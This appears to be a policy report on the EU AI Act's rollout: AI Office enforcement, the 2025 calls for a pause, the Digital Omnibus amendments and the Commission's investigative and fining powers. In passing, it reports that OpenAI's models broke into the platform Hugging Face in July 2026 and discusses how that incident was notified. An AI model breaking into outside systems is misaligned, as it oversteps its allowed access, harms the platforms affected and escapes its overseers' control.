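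The late guidance is another reason. In Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, recorded shortly before the guidelines came out, Luca Bertuzzi pointed out that companies still did not know exactly what would count as a general-purpose model, or when fine-tuning an existing model would create a new one. It would have been harsh to fine a company in August 2025 for misjudging a boundary the Commission had drawn two weeks earlier, but by the end of the year the late guidance was no longer much of an excuse.

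The Office was also new and small. Even in 2026, its AI safety unit had just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A team that size could hardly have run several contested investigations while also helping companies comply.

Some people who want firm enforcement accept much of this. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (May 2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, concluded that the collaborative phase had "served its purpose" of producing the Code and the guidelines. Christoph was more worried that the Office would carry on in the same way after August.

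### The case against it

The Office could not compel anyone to answer, so it learned most from the companies that were most willing to talk, which were not necessarily those with the riskiest models. It also had few other sources of information. The Act gives companies that build on a model the right to complain about its provider, but the Office set up a dedicated channel for these complaints only around the start of enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the channel among the tools that support the new powers.

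The AI Office lacked enforcement powers in this period because the Act set a later date for them. Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how lawmakers could have chosen differently. The largest platforms had to comply with that law from August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. But Christoph argues that platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality took them more seriously once the Commission was requesting information and publishing preliminary findings.

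If that is right, binding questions can achieve much of the effect of enforcement even without fines. The EU could then have let the Commission demand information from model providers in August 2025 and held back the fines for a year. But Christoph also notes that the platform team was larger and had years of experience from EU competition law, so it could use such powers at once.

The training summaries are a rough test of whether cooperation was enough. The dialogues may have helped, but most of the large developers published a summary only around the start of enforcement, months after the dialogues had begun.

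Critics also fear that if a company does half of what the Code calls for during the lenient year and hears no complaint, it may come to regard that half as the standard. Christoph wanted the Office to send information requests to all signatories around the start of enforcement, before gaps "harden into accepted practice". The Office replies that it announced from the beginning when the lenience would end. It sent its first formal requests three weeks after that date.

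Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, still complained in the early autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). According to Wilson Sonsini, the bodies that had already called for strong enforcement of AI rules included the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

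In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results independently. Dialogue with providers has the same limitation, because the Office's staff can discuss a test result with a company without being able to repeat the test.

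Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, made a similar point after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. 高 reports that he complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and that he called on the Office to use its powers more actively. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. These accounts can both be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the blog post or if the Office kept the notification confidential.

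The Commission has good reason for some of the secrecy, since Article 78 of the Act obliges it to protect trade secrets and public security, and a Model Report can contain details that would help an attacker. Those reasons hardly apply to totals. The Office could publish how many notifications it received in the first year and how many non-signatories sent the report it had asked for, without revealing anything about a particular model.

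## Calls for a pause in 2025 and the Commission's proposal

For much of 2025, companies and governments asked the European Commission to postpone the AI Act. Some wanted the delay to include the duties of model providers, which were due to begin on 2 August. The Commission refused in July. In November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools that rank job applicants, but kept the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

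### Who asked for what

At a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy minister of industry and trade, suggested a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reported his suggestion and a Commission spokesperson's reply that all options were still open. Roccia noted in *A view from Brussels* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also declined to rule out postponing some parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late.

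Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, called the Act "confusing" because it was to take effect without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. The missing standards were for high-risk systems. In July Kristersson wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asking for a grace period, as MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) later reported.

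CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, was more concerned with models. Its senior vice-president, Daniel Friedlaender, complained in June that critical parts of the Act were missing "just weeks before rules kick in" (KFGO). Those rules were the model duties, and the Code of Practice for them was overdue.

The best-known request was an open letter to the Commission on 3 July. The chief executives of 44 companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI, signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). The EU AI Champions Initiative, the lobby group behind the letter, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. If lawmakers had agreed, the model duties would have begun in August 2027 and the rules for the recruitment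 tool in August 2028.

Most of the well-known signatories mainly use AI or build products on other companies' models. Mistral was an exception, since it would have to meet the model duties itself. It signed the Code of Practice four weeks later, even though it had asked for a delay.

American companies also wanted more time. *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters report carried by Citizen Digital, listed Alphabet and Meta among those asking for a years-long delay. China Daily reported that the US government had also lobbied for a delay.

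Smaller European companies made a narrower request. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* asked to delay only the high-risk rules, until at least August 2027 and at least six months after the standards, test environments and guidance were ready.

| Who | Model duties | High-risk rules | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Kavalírek, Czech deputy minister | Yes | Yes | Two years |
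| Ulf Kristersson, Swedish prime minister | Not singled out | Yes, judging by the reference to standards | Not specified |
| CCIA Europe | Yes | Not singled out | Open-ended |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | Yes | Yes | Two years |
| Alphabet, Meta and other US companies | As part of the whole Act | As part of the whole Act | "Years" |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | No | Yes | At least one year |

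### The refusal of 4 July

The day after the chief executives' letter, a Bloomberg journalist asked the Commission when it would decide whether to stop the clock. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). He explained that the Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law and that the Commission had to enforce them.

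This was correct but incomplete. The Commission cannot suspend a law, but it can propose an amendment, and Regnier mentioned in the same answer that a package to simplify digital laws was due later that year. He also said that the date from which signatories would commit to the Code of Practice was open to discussion. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* took this to mean that the Code might not take effect until the end of 2025. The Commission published the Code six days after the briefing.

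Another journalist asked about an interview Virkkunen had given to Politico that week. According to the journalist, Virkkunen had said that the standards would be ready in August, that the Commission would then decide whether to stop the clock, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The journalist objected that the standards would not be final before the summer of 2026. Regnier stood by Virkkunen but gave no date, and added that the standards mattered mainly for the high-risk rules.

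The refusal was therefore less firm than the headlines suggested, at least for high-risk systems. The Commission still hoped the standards would arrive in time, and Virkkunen had already linked the start date to them.

### How the Commission's position changed

On 9 July, 52 organisations, academics and other experts wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. They did not regard Regnier's answer as final. Their *Open letter* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, responded to public statements by the Commission and to recent meetings of member states.

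The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then missed their deadline of 31 August. On 22 September, Commission official Yvo Volman told members of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). This wording did not rule out a partial delay.

By then the Commission was collecting views on its simplification package. It received 512 responses between 16 September and 14 October, 63 per cent of them from companies and business associations. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) summarises them. Most businesses wanted a later start for the high-risk rules but disagreed on the method. Some wanted the rules to begin on time with a year without penalties. Others wanted to postpone the rules by 6 to 24 months, until the standards were out. A third group preferred different dates for different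 industries, such as medical devices and railways.

In its summary of the feedback on AI, the Commission mentioned no request to move the dates for general-purpose models, but it noted that several large businesses, especially non-European ones, wanted a different threshold for systemic risk. The summary covers hundreds of submissions in a few paragraphs, so the Commission may have left out requests for later dates. The 44 chief executives had asked for later dates two months before the consultation opened, and at least one industry submission in 2026 still called for a pause in the model rules until August 2028 or later.

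Shortly before the proposal was published, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a one-year grace period. PYMNTS's *European Commission Considering Delaying Full Implementation of AI Act by a Year* (2025) summarised the plan on 7 November as relief for the "most advanced AI models", which made it sound like a change to the rules for models with systemic risk. The proposal contained no such grace period. Its closest provision gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market six more months, until 2 February 2027, to start marking their output as AI-made.

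### The conditional start dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposed regulation to amend the AI Act. Its main idea was to start the high-risk rules once companies had the tools to comply with them.

The Commission would first check whether "adequate measures" to support compliance were available. These could be harmonised standards, guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If it found that they were, it would confirm this in a formal decision.

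The rules for high-risk systems would apply 6 months after the Commission's decision for listed uses, such as recruitment, and 12 months after it for regulated products, such as medical devices. They would apply to listed uses by 2 December 2027 and to products by 2 August 2028 at the latest, even if the Commission had made no decision.

Start for listed uses = decision + 6 months, or 2 December 2027, whichever is earlier

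Start for regulated products = decision + 12 months, or 2 August 2028, whichever is earlier

| Date of the Commission's decision | Start for the recruitment tool | Start for a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the second row, the six months from the decision would end on 1 January 2028. This is after the fixed date, so the fixed date applies to the recruitment tool. The Act's original dates were 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products, so the longest possible delays were 16 months and 12 months respectively.

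Member states asked why the Commission had not simply chosen later dates. The Commission answered in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation from 15 December, that the original timetable had not matched the time needed for preparations, and that it wanted to link the start to the availability of the tools. It also planned to write guidelines to fill the gap where standards were especially late, so it could have started the countdown before all the standards were finished.

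This flexibility would have left companies unsure when the rules would apply. The maker of the recruitment tool would have known the latest possible date from the beginning, but the rules could have applied much earlier, with only six months' notice. The Commission itself would also have decided which measures were adequate. Lawmakers later dropped the conditional part and kept the two latest dates.

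### What the proposal left alone

The Commission proposed adding the conditional start dates for high-risk systems to Article 113, which sets the AI Act's dates of application, along with a technical provision on other product laws. It did not change the clause that had started the model duties on 2 August 2025. It also kept 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, when its powers to investigate and fine model providers began. It proposed other changes to Article 111 but kept that article's deadline of 2 August 2027 for legacy models.

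Some of the proposed changes concerned general-purpose models, but none affected when the duties for these models applied. The Commission proposed giving up its power to make a code of practice for the models generally valid across the EU. It wanted to let model providers, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias. It also proposed a larger role for the AI Office in supervising systems whose provider had developed the underlying model.

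The Commission justified the delay by citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities and of the bodies that assess high-risk products. Those problems concern high-risk systems. The Commission noted in the proposal that the duties for general-purpose models already applied.

CCIA Europe (2025) welcomed the Commission's proposal but wanted deeper reform of the EU's digital laws. Consumer and labour organisations objected to reopening the Act at all. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warned that the change could upset a careful balance of interests.

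AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, criticised the Commission for skipping an impact assessment. The Commission had called its amendments technical and argued that there were no real alternatives to compare. AK Europa has the better argument, because businesses had suggested three ways of delaying the high-risk rules that the Commission could have compared. The Commission had also acknowledged in its staff document that a later start could delay the benefits for fundamental rights, although it considered this proportionate.

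### Standards and guidance

The main argument for delay was that standards were missing, and for high-risk systems it was a good argument. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, and in some cases it can assess its own product instead of paying an outside body to do so. In the spring 2025 consultation, 62 companies that develop AI, or 77.5 per cent of those answering, named the lack of standards and other support as their main obstacle.

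EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a position paper on behalf of European AI start-ups and smaller companies, predicted that the standards would probably not be ready in time. This proved right, as CCIA Europe (2026) was still complaining about their absence in May 2026, three months before the original start date. The Commission replied that standards are voluntary, which is legally correct but little help to a small company without a legal department.

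This argument does not work for general-purpose models, because the Commission had requested the delayed standards only for the high-risk requirements. Model providers have the Code of Practice instead, and they do not have to wait for a national authority or an outside assessor.

Model providers had a fairer complaint about late guidance, at least in July 2025, when the chief executives wrote their letter. The Code, the guidelines and the template for the training summary were all still unpublished. This could have justified a delay of a few months, but hardly one of two years, especially as the Act already gave providers a first year without fines. By the time of the November proposal, all three had been public for almost four months.

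In November the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so the maker of a borderline product could not be sure whether the rules covered it.

### Cost and competitiveness

There is little evidence on cost. In its original 2021 impact assessment, the Commission put the theoretical maximum cost of compliance at around €10,000 for a company with standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk.

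In September 2025 it surveyed companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. Of those who answered a question about costs without standards or similar tools, 20 per cent expected an increase of at least 80 per cent, and 26.67 per cent expected one of 20 to 50 per cent. The survey had only 44 respondents, and the percentages imply that either 15 or 30 of them answered this question. Their answers show that some companies were worried, but there are too few to support an estimate for the whole economy.

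The Commission expected its proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million. It could estimate savings for four measures, including the later start for high-risk rules and lighter duties for smaller companies. None of the four concerned the duties of model providers. Those duties cost money, particularly the safety evaluations for models with systemic risk, but the paperwork is probably a minor expense for a company that can afford to train such a model.

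The chief executives also argued that the Act endangered Europe's AI developers and the ability of other industries to use AI at scale. The claim about developers is weak for general-purpose models, because OpenAI and Google have the same duties as Mistral when they offer a model in the EU. However, a European developer is likely to sell more of its product at home, so it has less opportunity to avoid the rules.

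Many of the signatories build on other companies' models, and pausing the model duties would have taken away their right to documentation for two years. They had more to gain from a delay to the high-risk rules, which they might have to follow themselves.

There is also some evidence that lawmakers could help innovation without changing dates. In a study cited by EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, Luca Holst and colleagues found that some transparency requirements may affect innovation and recommended clearer legal definitions. At a Commission meeting on data policy in July 2025, a consumer organisation cited research by the European Investment Bank that ranked regulation fourth among the obstacles companies face, with skilled labour and energy costs at the top. That research covered business investment in general, so it provides little evidence about the AI Act.

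### Legal certainty, fairness and new risks

Supporters and opponents of a pause both appealed to legal certainty. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) asked the Commission to focus on implementing and enforcing the existing law. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that a pause would relieve the time pressure and let lawmakers examine whether the Act worked in practice.

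Those who called for a pause were right about the rules for high-risk systems. If the EU had kept the original date, companies would have known when to comply but not, in enough detail, how. Opponents of a pause were right about the duties of model providers, who already had their main guidance by late July 2025. After 2 August, postponing those duties would have meant suspending rules already in force, which would have made the law less predictable.

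Fairness to companies that had prepared is also a stronger argument against delay for models than for high-risk systems. Consumer groups and some standards bodies warned the Commission that a delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance. Few makers of high-risk systems could have finished that work without standards. But most of the leading model developers had signed the Code by November 2025, and suspending the duties for models would have helped the companies that had done least to prepare.

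New models also bring new risks, and leading developers release new general-purpose models every few months. A two-year pause in the rules for these models would have been especially harmful, because several generations would have reached the EU market before any provider had to assess their systemic risks. Under the timetable the chief executives had asked for, OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 under the Act, because the duty would have begun more than a year later.

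Delaying the high-risk rules carries a different risk. Job applicants rejected with the help of a biased ranking tool have to wait longer for the Act's protection, and their number grows as more employers buy such tools. The Commission accepted this risk because it believed companies could not apply the rules properly without standards. It had no comparable reason to delay the rules for models.

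## What the Digital Omnibus changed and what it left in place

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start. It postponed those rules but did not change any of the three dates for general-purpose AI models. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of many products that model providers build on their own models.

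### From proposal to law

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each adopted its own version, and their negotiators then worked out a common text.

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It kept most of the proposal but wanted fixed dates for the high-risk rules, according to its statement (republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, as *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*). It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

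Parliament followed on 26 March, voting 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions. It chose the same fixed dates and included its own ban on "nudifier" systems, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The two sides now agreed on the dates but failed to reach a deal in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for regulated products were probably the main obstacle. A table comparing the negotiating texts, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows that Parliament wanted the high-risk requirements to reach products such as toys and lifts only through the safety laws for those products. In the final deal, negotiators took this approach only for machinery.

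They reached that deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. On 16 June Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. That was 146 fewer votes in favour than in March. The smaller concession on products may explain some of the drop, but this is a guess.

The Council approved the law on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and entered into force three days later.

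### Why it had to pass before 2 August 2026

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, would have applied from 2 August 2026. If the amendment had entered into force in September, the maker of a recruitment tool would have had to follow those rules for a few weeks, without the standards that explain them, and then not again until December 2027.

By default, an EU law enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which for this law would have been 13 August. That would have been too late, so lawmakers chose the third day after publication instead. They explained the urgency in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the law's articles.

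The negotiations were less urgent for the model rules. If the talks had collapsed, the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers would still have begun on 2 August 2026, and the deadline for legacy models would have remained 2 August 2027.

### The old and new text of Articles 111 and 113

Article 113 of the AI Act sets the dates of application. Article 111 has special rules for systems and models that were already on the market. The amending law replaces, adds or deletes particular provisions and leaves all others unchanged.

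| Provision | Text of 2024 | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 113, general date | The Act applies from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Article 113, point (a) | Definitions, bans and staff knowledge of AI: 2 February 2025 | The same, but the new bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| **Article 113, point (b)** | **Duties of model providers, among other provisions: 2 August 2025** | **Unchanged** |
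| Article 113, point (c) | High-risk systems in regulated products: 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in listed uses: 2 December 2027; in regulated products: 2 August 2028 |
| Article 113, point (d) | Did not exist | Changes to other EU product laws: 27 July 2026 |
| Article 111(2) | Special treatment for high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Special treatment for those on the market before the new high-risk dates |
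| **Article 111(3)** | **Legacy models have to comply by 2 August 2027** | **Unchanged** |
| Article 111(4) | Did not exist | Older generative systems have to mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

The two rows in bold, together with the general date, produce the whole timetable for general-purpose models.

Under point (b) of Article 113, Chapter V of the Act, which contains the duties of model providers, applies from 2 August 2025. So does the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. The Commission's powers to investigate those providers are in Chapter IX, which point (b) does not mention. The fines and the investigative powers therefore both apply from the general date, 2 August 2026. Article 111(3) gives providers of legacy models until 2 August 2027 to comply.

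The amending law leaves unchanged the two timing provisions for general-purpose models, Article 113(b) and Article 111(3). In Article 113, it replaces points (a) and (c) and adds point (d). In Article 111, it replaces paragraph 2 and adds paragraph 4. The negotiators' table has no amendment to either model provision from the Commission, Parliament or the Council. The law firm Cooley also lists the model duties and the AI Office's enforcement powers among the provisions that kept their original schedule.

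The European Parliament's press release on the June vote quoted the two members who steered the law through Parliament. Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara spoke of extending "certain timelines" while preserving the Act's architecture. McNamara's narrower description is accurate, and a model provider that relied on Kokalari's would have been badly misled.

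### Fixed dates for high-risk systems

Lawmakers dropped the Commission's conditional start dates and kept only the latest dates in its proposal. The high-risk rules therefore apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready.

According to EPRS, the business group CCIA Europe had asked for these fixed dates, while SMEunited, which represents small companies, had wanted the start to depend on standards and official guidance.

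Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they bring back the original problem if the standards are late again. In recital 40, lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time". If the measures are not ready, the law provides no further extension, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act a second time.

The delay also leaves more systems exempt even after the rules take effect. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, once a company has lawfully sold a single unit, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same.

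Suppose the recruitment tool first went on sale in October 2026. Under the old text, its maker would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first day. Under the new text, the maker can sell the tool to private employers indefinitely without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design after 2 December 2027. Software companies update their products often, so many will probably lose this protection eventually.

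If the tool is intended for public authorities, its maker and those authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline was already in the 2024 text, although Cooley's table of changes presents it as new.

Legacy models do not get the same treatment. Their providers have to comply by 2 August 2027 even if they never change the model.

### One supervisor for a provider's model and its products

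The amending law made larger changes to supervision. Under the old Article 75, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was built on. The new text gives the Office exclusive competence over such systems, so national authorities can no longer act against their providers on their own.

Lawmakers also extended Article 75 to cover all providers in the same corporate group, so a company can no longer avoid the AI Office by training the model in one subsidiary and selling the chatbot through another. The Office supervises a company that uses such a system if that company is the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities supervise other users.

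National authorities keep four kinds of systems even when one group makes both the model and the system:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems from law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

The Office's sole competence is broader for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one. It covers these systems regardless of who developed the underlying model, and this part of Article 75 does not include the four exceptions.

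Under Parliament's March position, the authority in the member state where a platform has its main establishment could have acted if the Commission had not opened proceedings for the same infringement, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law does not include this power.

A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request. It must do so through its country's single point of contact, which most member states were late in naming. The Office then has four months to say that it intends to act or explain why it will not. The authority cannot take over the case if it disagrees with the answer.

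The case for a single supervisor is that faults in a chatbot often come from its model. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers, the AI Office can examine the model's safety tests and the product's filters together, while a national authority would be responsible only for the product. A single supervisor also spares the company 27 different interpretations of the rules.

The risk is that nobody acts when the AI Office is too busy. The law gave the Office more work but no budget for it. Article 64 now provides that the Office is to have "adequate resources", but this is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and guarantees no particular number of staff.

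Platforms already assess their risks under the Digital Services Act, and recital 32 makes those assessments the starting point for examining AI on the platform. Under the same recital, the Commission can use information from proceedings under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission may have to ask for some documents twice.

### Powers and penalties for AI systems

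Articles 75a to 75d set out how the AI Office supervises these systems. This supervision is separate from the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, although the same company may be subject to both. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the articles began to apply on 2 August 2026.

The Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives has to be correct. It has to answer a formal decision, and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review that decision.

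Officials can also inspect a company remotely or on site. On site, they can enter its premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission, the court checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary.

The power of entry covers only premises in the EU. If a company has all its engineers and servers in Toronto, the Office has to rely on remote inspection and on orders to give access to the system or to preserve data.

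A formal case begins when the Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and decides to investigate. The company can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of pursuing the case. The Office needs a reason to reopen the case later, such as a broken commitment or misleading information. Before finding a breach, the Office has to send the company its preliminary findings, and the company has rights of defence and access to the file. The Office has to publish its final decision, including the company's name and any fine.

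The fines follow Article 99 of the Act. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover: €35 million or 7 per cent for a banned practice, €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentages determine the maximum:

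Banned practice: 7% × €2 billion = €140 million

Most other breaches: 3% × €2 billion = €60 million

Misleading information: 1% × €2 billion = €20 million

The Office can also impose daily payments to make a company comply, for example with an inspection or a demand for information. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover:

€2 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ €274,000 per day

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office can also recover its costs in cases where it establishes a breach. It has five years to act, and for a continuous or repeated infringement that period starts when the infringement ends.

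For now, the Office can apply these powers mainly to banned practices and transparency duties. It will have much more to enforce from 2 December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems in listed uses begin. Providers under its supervision will then also report serious incidents with those systems to the Office.

### The Code of Practice and other changes for model providers

The old Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code of practice and make it generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, which is a binding decision on how to carry out a law. The new text removes this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers model providers' duties, taking into account the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

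The change makes little difference to signatories of the Code of Practice. The Commission never used its old power to give the Code general validity, and signatories can still use the Code to show compliance. In recital 41, lawmakers noted that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. However, the Commission can no longer give the Code general validity, which would have increased the pressure on companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

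The Commission's proposal to let model providers process sensitive personal data to correct bias became Article 4a. The Council and Parliament narrowed it to cases where the processing is strictly necessary. A provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must then restrict access to the sensitive data, withhold it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias.

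The Omnibus changed Article 25, which requires the maker of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access the maker needs. The article now explicitly names suppliers of AI models, and breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. From 2 December 2027, the company that trained the language model will therefore need such an agreement with the maker of the recruitment tool, in addition to the documentation it already owes.

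### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a way that software can detect, for instance with a hidden watermark. The duty applies to systems, not models, but it affects most large model providers because they also run chatbots or image generators.

The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that date. For older systems, the Commission and the Council wanted a deadline of 2 February 2027, while Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. They agreed on 2 December 2026.

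That is four months after 2 August, and recital 38 gives the same figure. Some summaries say three months. One is the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, which gives the correct deadline in the same sentence. The error probably comes from earlier in the negotiations. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reported in March that Parliament's committees wanted a three-month period, which matches Parliament's November date.

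The extra time covered only machine-readable marking. From 2 August 2026, providers of older chatbots still had to make sure people knew they were talking to an AI system.

The new bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material also began on 2 December 2026 and apply to both old and new systems. They cover general image generators as well as tools made to produce such material. A provider breaks the law if it has not put reasonable safeguards in place and its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material without significant technical modification.

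### One company with a model and a chatbot

Larkfield, the hypothetical company in Toronto, released its language model in the EU on 20 October 2025. Suppose it launched a chatbot built on that model on 3 November 2025, and that the chatbot can also generate images. In June 2027 it will release a version that ranks job applicants.

| Duty | Date for Larkfield | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Model: documentation, copyright policy and training summary | 20 October 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The Commission, through the AI Office |
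| Model: duties for systemic risk | From August 2025, when Larkfield had to notify the Commission; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Chatbot: original bans, such as social scoring | 3 November 2025 | The AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbot: telling people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | The AI Office |
| Chatbot: machine-readable marking of output | 2 December 2026 | The AI Office |
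| Chatbot: safeguards against the newly banned images | 2 December 2026 | The AI Office |
| Recruitment version: high-risk requirements | 2 December 2027, but only if Larkfield significantly changes the design from then on | The AI Office |

If Larkfield had launched the chatbot on 15 September 2026, it would have had to mark the output from that day. If it had released the recruitment version in December 2027, it would have had to meet the high-risk requirements at once.

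If a German company unrelated to Larkfield licenses the model and builds its own chatbot, a German authority supervises the chatbot and the Commission still supervises the model. If the chatbot then becomes part of a very large online platform, the AI Office takes over supervising the chatbot.

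## What the Commission can do since 2 August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, test the model and require the provider to take it off the EU market. It can also fine the provider. The AI Office still prefers to start with an informal dialogue, but a provider that refuses to cooperate now risks a penalty.

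The Commission's powers are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act. The European Commission's web pages *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* have the current wording. The provision on complaints is in *Article 89*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk.

| Article | Trigger | Formal step | Provider's rights | Cost of refusing |
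|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitoring by the AI Office, or a complaint from a downstream provider | None against the provider yet | None at this stage | None |
| 90 | The scientific panel suspects a serious risk or an unclassified model with systemic risk | Alert to the AI Office | None at this stage | None |
| 91 | The Commission needs information to assess compliance | Request for information | To know the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Fine |
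| 92 | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risk | Evaluation, with a request for access | To know the reasons and to object to outside experts | Fine |
| 93 | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | Request for measures, up to recall | To offer commitments, if the model has systemic risk | Fine |
| 101 | Intentional or negligent breach, or one of the refusals above | Preliminary findings, then a decision | To reply, see the file and go to court | – |

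The Commission can skip some steps. It can request information without waiting for a complaint, and it can require a company to publish a missing training summary without first testing the model.

### Complaints and reports from insiders

Under Article 89 the AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act, including whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. Downstream providers have the right to complain about the provider of the model they build on.

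Suppose a German company licenses the model from Larkfield, the hypothetical company in Toronto, for a customer service chatbot and finds that the documentation omits the model's known weaknesses in German. Its complaint must name a contact point at Larkfield, describe the facts, cite the provisions it thinks Larkfield has breached and explain why.

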